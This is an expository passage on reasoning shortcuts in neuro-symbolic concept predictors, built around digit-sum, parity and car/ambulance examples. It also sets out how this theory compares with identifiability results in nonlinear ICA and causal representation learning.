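Suppose a network has learned a valid map α on one task, and someone reuses its concept extractor for a second task with an inference layer β′ and a set S′ of concept combinations. When the true concepts are g, the extractor outputs α(g), and the new rules turn this into the label β′(α(g)). The correct label is β′(g). The map is therefore harmless for the new task exactly when

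β′(α(g)) = β′(g) for every g in S′.

This is the definition of a valid map, applied to the new rules and the new support. A map passes the test exactly when it would have stayed valid if the network had trained on both tasks from the start. So the maps that an additional training task removes, which Marconato and colleagues counted in 2023, are the ones that cause errors if that task comes later.

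With such an encoder, every valid map is harmless only if the old label determines the new one. Otherwise, two vectors g and h share an old label but have different new ones. The map that sends g to h and leaves everything else unchanged is valid, but it gives g the wrong new label. For example, a network trained on sums can safely predict whether the sum exceeds 9, whichever valid map it has learned, but not the product, because 3 + 5 = 4 + 4 while 3 × 5 ≠ 4 × 4.

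A new task can also differ from the training task only in which combinations of concepts appear. The 2026 overview considers a network that reads each digit separately and learns both the sum and the product of two pairs, 4 with 5 and 3 with 2. Swapping 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 fits all four labels, although Marconato and colleagues write that only the intended reading does. The swap is harmless as long as the network sees only those pairs. Given a 2 and a 4, however, the network reads 3 and 5 and gives the sum as 8 instead of 6.

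### Swapped digits and flipped bits

A joint encoder that reads two digits in swapped order maps (a, b) to (b, a). The table shows the test applied to several new tasks, assuming all 100 digit pairs occur.

| New task | Pairs with a wrong label |
|---|---|
| Sum | 0 |
| Product | 0 |
| Size of the difference, ignoring the sign | 0 |
| Left digit minus right digit | 90 |
| Whether the left digit is larger | 90 |
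| The two-digit number that the images spell | 90 |

Whether a wrong concept map does harm can depend on how a larger system uses the network. Suppose the network swaps the two digits it is given, and the system uses it to add 35 and 41. If the system gives it the two tens digits together and then the two units digits together, the network outputs (4, 3) and (1, 5), and the system computes 41 + 35 = 76, which is correct. If the system gives it one whole number at a time, the network outputs 53 and 14, and the answer is 67.

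A network trained on three-bit parity may flip the first two bits and read the third correctly. This does not affect any rule that depends only on the third bit and on whether the first two agree, but it does affect a majority vote. When the first two bits differ, the third decides the vote and the result is correct. When the first two agree, flipping both reverses the result, so four of the eight vectors get the wrong label.

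The flip arranges the eight vectors into four pairs, and a yes-or-no rule is safe if it gives both members of each pair the same answer. Of the 256 possible rules, 2⁴ = 16 are safe. If nobody knows which of the four valid maps for separate encoders the network has learned, the rule must be safe for all of them. Only parity, its opposite, "always yes" and "always no" meet this condition.

### The ambulance

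In Marconato and colleagues' original 2023 version of the ambulance example, the ambulance reuses the car's concept extractor and may cross red lights only in an emergency. The table shows what the ambulance does in an emergency with three extractors, all of which give the car the correct action every time.

| True situation | Correct action | Extractor reports only a red light for every "stop" scene | Extractor reports only a pedestrian for every "stop" scene | Extractor adds a red light to every pedestrian |
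|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | go | go | go | go |
| Pedestrian only | stop | go | stop | stop |
| Red light only | go | go | stop | go |
| Both | stop | go | stop | stop |

The extractor that reports only red lights, which is the faulty car from earlier sections, makes the ambulance drive on whenever there is a pedestrian, which endangers lives. The one that reports only pedestrians makes it wait at every red light, which wastes time. Both fail the test, so a failure does not show how serious the errors are. The extractor in the last column passes. Outside emergencies, the ambulance follows the car's rule, and none of the three extractors does any harm.

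The number of valid maps does not measure this risk. Annotating the pedestrian in every training situation leaves only the four valid maps that work for both vehicles. Annotating the red light instead also leaves four, but three of them are harmful. One of the three turns a pedestrian and a red light together into a red light alone, so the ambulance drives on. For applications like this, the 2026 overview recommends directly supervising the concepts that a later task must distinguish.

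The test assumes that the extractor stays fixed. If training continues on the new task, a shortcut can spread to new concepts. Marconato and colleagues describe a predictor that confuses pedestrians with red lights and is then trained on a rule that also requires stopping at stop signs. The predictor may learn to treat stop signs as red lights too, because both require stopping.

### Correct labels with wrong explanations

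The extractor that adds a red light to every pedestrian is safe for both vehicles, but when the car stops for a pedestrian at a green light, the explanation wrongly includes a red light as a second cause. A map can therefore pass the test for every planned task and still mislead people about why the system acted as it did.

An explanation is also a function of the concept vector, so the same test applies to it. If the explanation lists every concept, that function is the identity and the condition becomes α(g) = g, which only the intended map satisfies. A vaguer explanation is correct for more maps. "There was a reason to stop" is correct for all 27 of the car's valid maps, but it gives no information beyond the action itself.

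Wrong concepts can also undermine formal verification, in which a program checks whether a system always has a required property. Designers can state the property in terms of concepts that a trained extractor defines. Suppose a regulator requires the ambulance to stop for every pedestrian, and the program checks that it stops whenever the extractor reports one. The faulty car's extractor never reports a pedestrian, so the check succeeds even though, in an emergency, this ambulance drives on whenever a pedestrian is in its way.

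### Errors that can be undone

Some maps fail the test but are easy to correct. If a network reverses the order of two digits, exchanging its two outputs corrects it. One labelled pair of different digits is enough to detect the reversal, provided that the intended and reversed orders are the only possibilities. If a network has shuffled the ten digit names, nine labelled images of different digits determine the whole shuffle, because the last digit takes the remaining name.

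Renaming the outputs can repair a map for a new task exactly when the map never sends two vectors in S′ with different new labels to the same output. If this holds, each output can take the name of any vector in S′ that produces it, and the new rules then give the correct label. Invertible maps always meet this condition. The faulty car's map does not meet it for the ambulance, because "red light only" and "pedestrian only" have the same output, and no renaming can make the ambulance cross in the first case and stop in the second. The best available repair is to rename that output to "red light or pedestrian" and always stop, which is safe but makes the ambulance stop at red lights it could cross.

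*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* proposes averaging the network's output over the symmetries of the rules, which leads to a similar compromise. After averaging over all rearrangements of the car's "stop" class, the model gives every "stop" image a two-thirds probability of containing a pedestrian. The ambulance then has a warning, but still cannot detect when the road is clear.

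An invertible map can still be hard to undo. For example, one symmetry of three-bit parity swaps 000 and 011 and leaves every other vector unchanged. Renaming or flipping individual bits cannot reverse this swap, so the correction needs a table of whole concept vectors. For 21 yes-or-no concepts, such a table could have more than two million entries.

Researchers sometimes train without concept labels and match the outputs to annotated concepts afterwards. According to the 2026 overview, this works only if the network has learned the true concepts, though their order may differ and each may be changed in an invertible way. Marconato and colleagues consider it unlikely that a network would learn them by chance. Matching can restore digits that the network has shuffled, but it cannot separate two digits that the network reads as the same.

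Results that Bortolotti and colleagues reported in 2025 for the odd-or-even task show how much collapse can interfere with recovering the true concepts. Their collapse score is 0 if a network uses every concept value and rises towards 1 as it uses fewer. Two methods that learned the rules as well as the concepts scored 0.80, which corresponds to using two of the ten digits. Their concept F1 was only 7 out of 100, even after the best one-to-one matching with the true concepts. DeepProbLog, which was given the correct rule, had a collapse score of 0.36 and a concept F1 of 43.

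Contrastive learning, which trains a network to give altered copies of an image the same concepts and different images different ones, reduced the collapse but did not improve the concept F1. This may be because the collapse score counts a digit as used even if the network outputs it only occasionally, so a map with a low score may still not be invertible.

### When the rules are learned too

Some models learn the inference layer together with the concepts. Without given rules or concept labels, the concepts are *anonymous*: the first output has no name until a person works out what it represents. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore define success for the pair of learned functions. A model has the *intended semantics* if

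α(g) = ψ(P(g)) and β(c) = β\*(P⁻¹(ψ⁻¹(c))),

where P reorders the concepts, ψ applies an invertible function to each concept separately, and β\* is the true inference layer. The learned layer reverses both changes before it applies the true rule.

For example, a network might map every digit d to 9 − d, so that a 3 and a 5 become 6 and 4. If the learned layer computes 18 minus the sum of its inputs, it outputs 18 − 10 = 8, which is correct. It would also be correct for any other two digits, including combinations absent from training. For two digits, there are 2 × (10!)², or about 2.6 × 10¹³, such pairs of concept map and learned layer. The definition treats them all as equivalent, and the data don't favour any of them. When Bortolotti and colleagues count shortcuts, they subtract all of these equivalent pairs from the solutions that fit the labels.

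Fixing the rules in advance removes most of this freedom. If the inference layer must add its inputs, the network that reads 3 and 5 as 6 and 4 answers 10, which contradicts the label, 8. With complete data, only two of the 2.6 × 10¹³ relabellings fit the labels, the identity and the swap of the two digits. Read literally, the definition also accepts the swap, because addition gives the same result in either order. But Bortolotti and colleagues subtract only the identity in their count for fixed rules, so the swap counts as a shortcut. That is the natural choice if the rules already call one output "left digit" and the other "right digit".

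Learned rules can also turn a harmless concept map into a harmful one. In another version of the odd-or-even task, the training pairs were two even digits, two odd digits, or an odd digit followed by an even one. A model can fit them by replacing even digits with 0 and odd digits with 1, then subtracting the second number from the first. For an even digit followed by an odd one, which never occurs in training, this gives −1 instead of 1. If the model were given the correct rule, the same concept map would produce the right label for every pair.

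Bortolotti and colleagues trained a concept bottleneck model, which predicts labels through a layer of concepts, on this dataset. Its label F1 was 99 out of 100 on the kinds of pairs it had trained on and 1 on the missing kind. Adding concept labels for all the training data raised F1 on the missing kind only to 40. It reached 97 when the model also learned the rule directly from true concepts and their labels.

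### Whether concepts need their names

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues set the strict standard that the network's concept distribution must match the true one for every input. The test supports this standard when future tasks are unknown. If α changes a vector g, a rule that gives g and α(g) different labels will expose the error, so only the identity map is harmless for every possible task. People who write new rules also rely on the concept names. Someone who adds an exception for red lights assumes that the output called "red light" responds to red lights, and has no reason to check for a relabelling that had no effect under the old rules.

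The argument for accepting recovery up to symmetry is that annotations to separate two maps would bring no benefit if neither the training labels nor any planned use distinguishes between them. A calculator that only adds pairs of digits doesn't need their order. If someone later needs the order, a labelled pair can supply it, whereas ruling out every shortcut of a joint encoder on addition would take annotations for 98 of the 100 pairs.

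That saving is possible only if the network has not merged any concepts, and the labels alone do not guarantee this for a joint encoder. The definition by Bortolotti and colleagues requires each change to be invertible, which rules out merged concepts, so the faulty car fails under either standard. The two standards disagree about invertible relabellings, such as the swapped digits or the pair of flipped bits. In both cases, one well-chosen labelled example is enough to restore the names once other evidence has ruled out the remaining maps.

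## Comparison with identifiability in causal representation learning

Researchers in a neighbouring field have long accepted recovering hidden variables up to relabelling as success. They use independent component analysis (ICA) to recover hidden variables from measurements that mix them, such as the separate voices in a room from several microphones. In causal representation learning, they do the same for inputs such as images, and also allow the hidden variables to affect one another, as when a red light makes a car brake. The hidden variables are unlabelled in both cases, and much of the theory is about whether the data determine them.

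Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a model identifiable if different parameters never produce the same distribution of data. In their coin example, we can learn the probability of heads from enough flips. But if a computer draws a number from a normal distribution and prints "heads" when it is at least zero, the probability of heads depends only on the mean divided by the standard deviation. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 therefore gives the same distribution of results as a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4, and we can't tell them apart however many flips we see.

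### Rival solutions that fit the data

Suppose two microphones each record a weighted sum of two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, both with a standard normal distribution. Then (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2 are also independent and standard normal, so a model with these as its hidden variables fits the recordings equally well. These new variables are the original signals rotated by 45 degrees, with one sign changed, and a rotation by any other angle works too.

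Rotating independent signals can make them dependent if they are not normal. For example, if two independent signals are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, rotating them by 45 degrees makes them dependent, because whenever one rotated variable is zero the other is not. ICA can recover independent signals that are not normal from their weighted sums, up to order and scale.

This fix fails when the mixing function can be any invertible function. In *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998) showed that infinitely many solutions then always exist, and they explained how to construct families of them. They published a fuller version in 1999.

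For example, suppose the volumes of two speakers are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the measurements are their sum and difference. One such rival has the sum as its first variable and, as its second, the position of the first speaker's volume within the range that the sum allows. If the volumes are 0.2 and 0.6, the sum is 0.8, so the first volume could be anything from 0 to 0.8, and its position is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. This position is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 whatever the sum, so the rival's two variables are independent. Together they determine both volumes, so the rival explains every measurement, but neither variable is a speaker's volume.

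Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, constructed rivals whose variables have exactly the same distribution as the true ones. Their method works for any two or more independent variables with a probability density:

1. Replace each variable by its percentile.
2. Convert each percentile to the matching value of a standard normal distribution.
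3. Rotate the resulting vector so that every new coordinate depends on every old one.
4. Undo the first two steps.

With two variables spread evenly between 0 and 1, the values 0.9 and 0.5 become 1.28 and 0 on the normal scale, 0.91 and 0.91 after the rotation above, and 0.82 and 0.82 when converted back to the 0-to-1 scale. If only the first true variable changes, from 0.9 to 0.5, both rival variables fall to 0.5. The rival and the true model produce the same images with the same frequencies, so no method can tell them apart from the images alone.

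The theorem covers arbitrary ways of generating data, but Locatello and colleagues point out that real data may have structure that a suitable method could exploit. They also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets. Random seeds and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without the true values of the hidden variables, a difficulty that users of neuro-symbolic predictors share.

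### What an auxiliary variable adds

One remedy is to record an auxiliary variable with each input, such as the time or a class label. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, trained a classifier to distinguish true pairs of input and auxiliary variable from pairs with a randomised auxiliary variable. They proved that this recovers the hidden variables under certain conditions.

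Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, proved a similar result for models that learn to generate the data. They assume that

x = f(z) + ε and p(z | u) = Π pᵢ(zᵢ | u), over every hidden variable i.

Here z is the vector of hidden variables, u is the auxiliary variable and ε is noise. The function f is unknown but maps different values of z to different points. Given u, the hidden variables must be independent. Each has a distribution from a broad class that includes the normal distribution, with k parameters that depend on u.

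Suppose u is the segment of a recording and two normal signals with mean zero change in variance from one segment to the next. The table shows what happens to the 45-degree rotation.

| Segment | Variance of s₁ | Variance of s₂ | Covariance of the rotated variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | −1.5 |

In segments 2 and 3 the rotated variables are correlated, so the rotation no longer satisfies the model. To exclude nonlinear alternatives as well, the theorem requires nk + 1 values of u, three in this example, for n hidden variables. The changes in the parameters must also be linearly independent. If both signals had variances of 1, 4 and 9 across the three segments, the changes would be linearly dependent, and the rotated variables would be independent in every segment.

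The proof compares two models that give the same distribution of x for every u. Khemakhem and colleagues first show that the distributions must also agree without the noise. The logarithm of the density then has three parts. One depends only on x and contains the unknown distortion that f causes, another depends only on u, and the last is a sum of products Tᵢ(zᵢ)λᵢ(u), where λᵢ(u) is a parameter and Tᵢ is a fixed function (the square, for the signals above). Subtracting the equation for one segment from the equations for the others cancels everything that depends only on x. This leaves nk linear equations, whose solution is

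T(z) = A T̃(z̃) + c,

where z̃ and T̃ belong to the rival model, A is an invertible matrix and c is a constant vector.

Under further smoothness conditions, A is a reordering if k is at least 2, or if k is 1 and the functions T are not monotonic. Each learned variable then depends on exactly one true variable. This result fails if the signals are normal and only their means change, because a rotation with adjusted means fits every segment, no matter how many are added.

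In a simulation with five hidden variables and 40 segments, the variables recovered by Khemakhem and colleagues' model had a mean correlation above 0.95 with the true ones. A standard variational autoencoder and two variants failed to recover them. Khemakhem and colleagues also tested an older ICA method that trains a network to classify the segments. When a single variable was enough to identify the segment, the network classified accurately without separating the variables, which closely resembles a reasoning shortcut. Their model avoided this problem because it must reproduce the whole distribution of the data.

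Other results use different additional information. An intervention provides data from before and after someone changes one hidden variable, such as images of the same street with the traffic lights on and then switched off. Paired observations record the same hidden variables in two sufficiently different ways. Training on several tasks can make hidden variables identifiable, as Marconato and colleagues noted in 2023. Sparsity conditions limit which measurements each hidden variable affects. For example, if one microphone picks up speakers A and B, another A and C, and the last B and C, each pair of microphones has exactly one speaker in common.

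### Matching the two theories

| | ICA with an auxiliary variable | Reasoning shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| How the input arises | Hidden variables pass through a one-to-one function, plus noise | Concepts and style pass through an invertible function (assumption A1) |
| Additional information | The auxiliary variable | The label and the rules |
| Variety in the data | Enough different values of the auxiliary variable | Enough different concept combinations |
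| Limits on the function | Sparse dependence, for example | Separate or shared encoders |
| What can remain undetermined | The order of the variables and a separate function of each | Symmetries of the rules, and maps that merge concepts |

The two fields are most alike in their need for varied data. In ICA, two signals that always grow louder together can't be told apart, and neither can the digits 4 and 5 in a neuro-symbolic task where they occur only beside each other. More examples of the same kind don't resolve either ambiguity, but one example of a different kind can. Some tasks remain ambiguous however varied the data, such as normal signals with changing means in ICA and three-bit parity with a joint encoder.

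Labels are a poorer match for auxiliary variables, because the hidden variables must be independent once the auxiliary variable is known, and knowing the label usually makes the concepts dependent. If the sum of two digits is 8, either digit determines the other. If the car has to stop and there is no red light, there must be a pedestrian. The theorem of Khemakhem and colleagues would therefore not apply with the label as u, even if the concepts were continuous. The label is useful instead because people supply the rule that links it to the concepts, whereas an ICA model has to learn how the auxiliary variable affects the hidden ones.

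The theories also use frequencies differently. Whether a concept map is valid depends only on which combinations occur, not how often, while ICA relies on the distribution of the hidden variables. This greatly affects how much information is needed. For 21 normal variables with changing means and variances, 21 × 2 + 1 = 43 suitable values of u are enough. For 21 yes-or-no concepts and a joint encoder, each of the 2,097,152 concept vectors would need its own label. ICA needs far less because independence and a smooth f link the readings of different inputs, while a joint encoder can treat every concept vector separately.

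The rival solutions in the two fields correspond only in part. On three-bit parity, a map that swaps 000 and 011 and leaves the other vectors unchanged resembles the rotated solutions in ICA, because how it reads one bit can depend on the others. The faulty car's map, which reads three situations as one, has no counterpart in ICA, where the model must reproduce the data and so cannot merge hidden states that produce different images. A neuro-symbolic predictor can merge them because it only has to predict labels. Adding a reconstruction penalty brings its objective closer to that of ICA.

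### Where the comparison fails

Concepts have finitely many values, so there are finitely many deterministic alternative solutions, and a program can often list or count them. In ICA, the alternative solutions form continuous families, such as rotations by any angle. ICA researchers therefore describe which transformations remain possible instead of counting solutions.

The usual ICA proofs also do not apply to discrete concepts, because they differentiate with respect to the hidden variables, and a digit, for example, cannot change by an infinitely small amount. Khemakhem and colleagues originally claimed that their ICA theorem covered discrete observations, then withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof. Their experiments still suggest that such data can be identifiable, and they suspect that a proof would need a different approach.

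Another difference is that the rules can fix which variable represents which concept. In ICA the order of the recovered variables is arbitrary, so a solution that swaps two speakers is equally good. In a neuro-symbolic predictor, the rules refer to "red light" and "pedestrian" by name, and a later rule may treat them differently. Rules can also exclude relabellings that ICA allows, such as reading every digit d as 9 − d when the label is a sum.

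Finally, shortcut theory assumes that the designer has chosen the right vocabulary. The 2023 shortcut count by Marconato and colleagues requires the true concepts and the model's concepts to have the same possible values. If traffic lights can be red, amber or green but the model has only red and green, there is no identity map, and someone has to decide whether reading amber as red is intended. ICA does not need a list of meaningful values in advance, although the theorem of Khemakhem and colleagues does fix the number of hidden variables.

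### Work that connects the two fields

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues based their description of how data are generated on causal representation learning. They noted that two remedies for shortcuts, training on several tasks and labelling some concepts, were already known to help in that field. They also suggested that logical rules could give that field a new way to make representations identifiable.

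For models that learn their rules, Bortolotti and colleagues define success as recovering the concepts and rules together up to relabelling, following the pattern of ICA. Assuming extremality, they prove that if every deterministic pair of concept map and learned rule that fits the labels is equivalent to the intended pair, then so is every optimal model. Digit addition meets this condition when the data are complete and there is one network for each digit image. A network that mapped two different digits to the same concept would lead to the same answer when either was added to a given third digit, although the sums differ. In their experiment, a concept bottleneck model that learned the rule scored 98 out of 100 on labels, 99 on concepts after matching and 100 on the rule. According to the same paper, Rajendran and colleagues studied in 2024 when possibly discrete concepts that a network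 represents linearly are identifiable. Their setting has data from several environments but no labels, so the two results apply to different problems.

However, the theorem does not use the main ingredients of ICA, which are independence of the hidden variables and changes in their distribution. Its condition depends on the number of deterministic solutions, as in the earlier work on shortcuts. The parallel with causal representation learning has therefore given this work a precise standard for success more than a new way to prove that a model meets it.

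The car example shows what the ICA assumptions could add. Suppose 40% of images show a red light and 10% show a pedestrian, independently. Then 54% show neither, 36% only a red light, 6% only a pedestrian and 4% both. Reconstruction reduces the 27 valid maps to the six symmetries. If the network's two outputs must also be independent across the dataset, the share of "neither" times the share of "both" must equal the product of the other two shares. Since 0.54 × 0.04 = 0.36 × 0.06, the intended map satisfies this condition, and so does the map that swaps the names "red light" and "pedestrian". The other four symmetries change the share of images read as "both" to 6% or 36%, which violates it. Knowing that red lights are more common than pedestrians would then be enough to choose between the remaining two maps.

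Independence would not be enough without reconstruction, because the faulty car never reports a pedestrian, and an output that never changes is independent of everything. It would also not be enough if red lights and pedestrians each appeared in half of the images. All four situations would then be equally common, and all six symmetries would preserve independence, much as every rotation does for normal signals. Real streets may not satisfy the independence assumption, since pedestrians tend to cross when cars have a red light.
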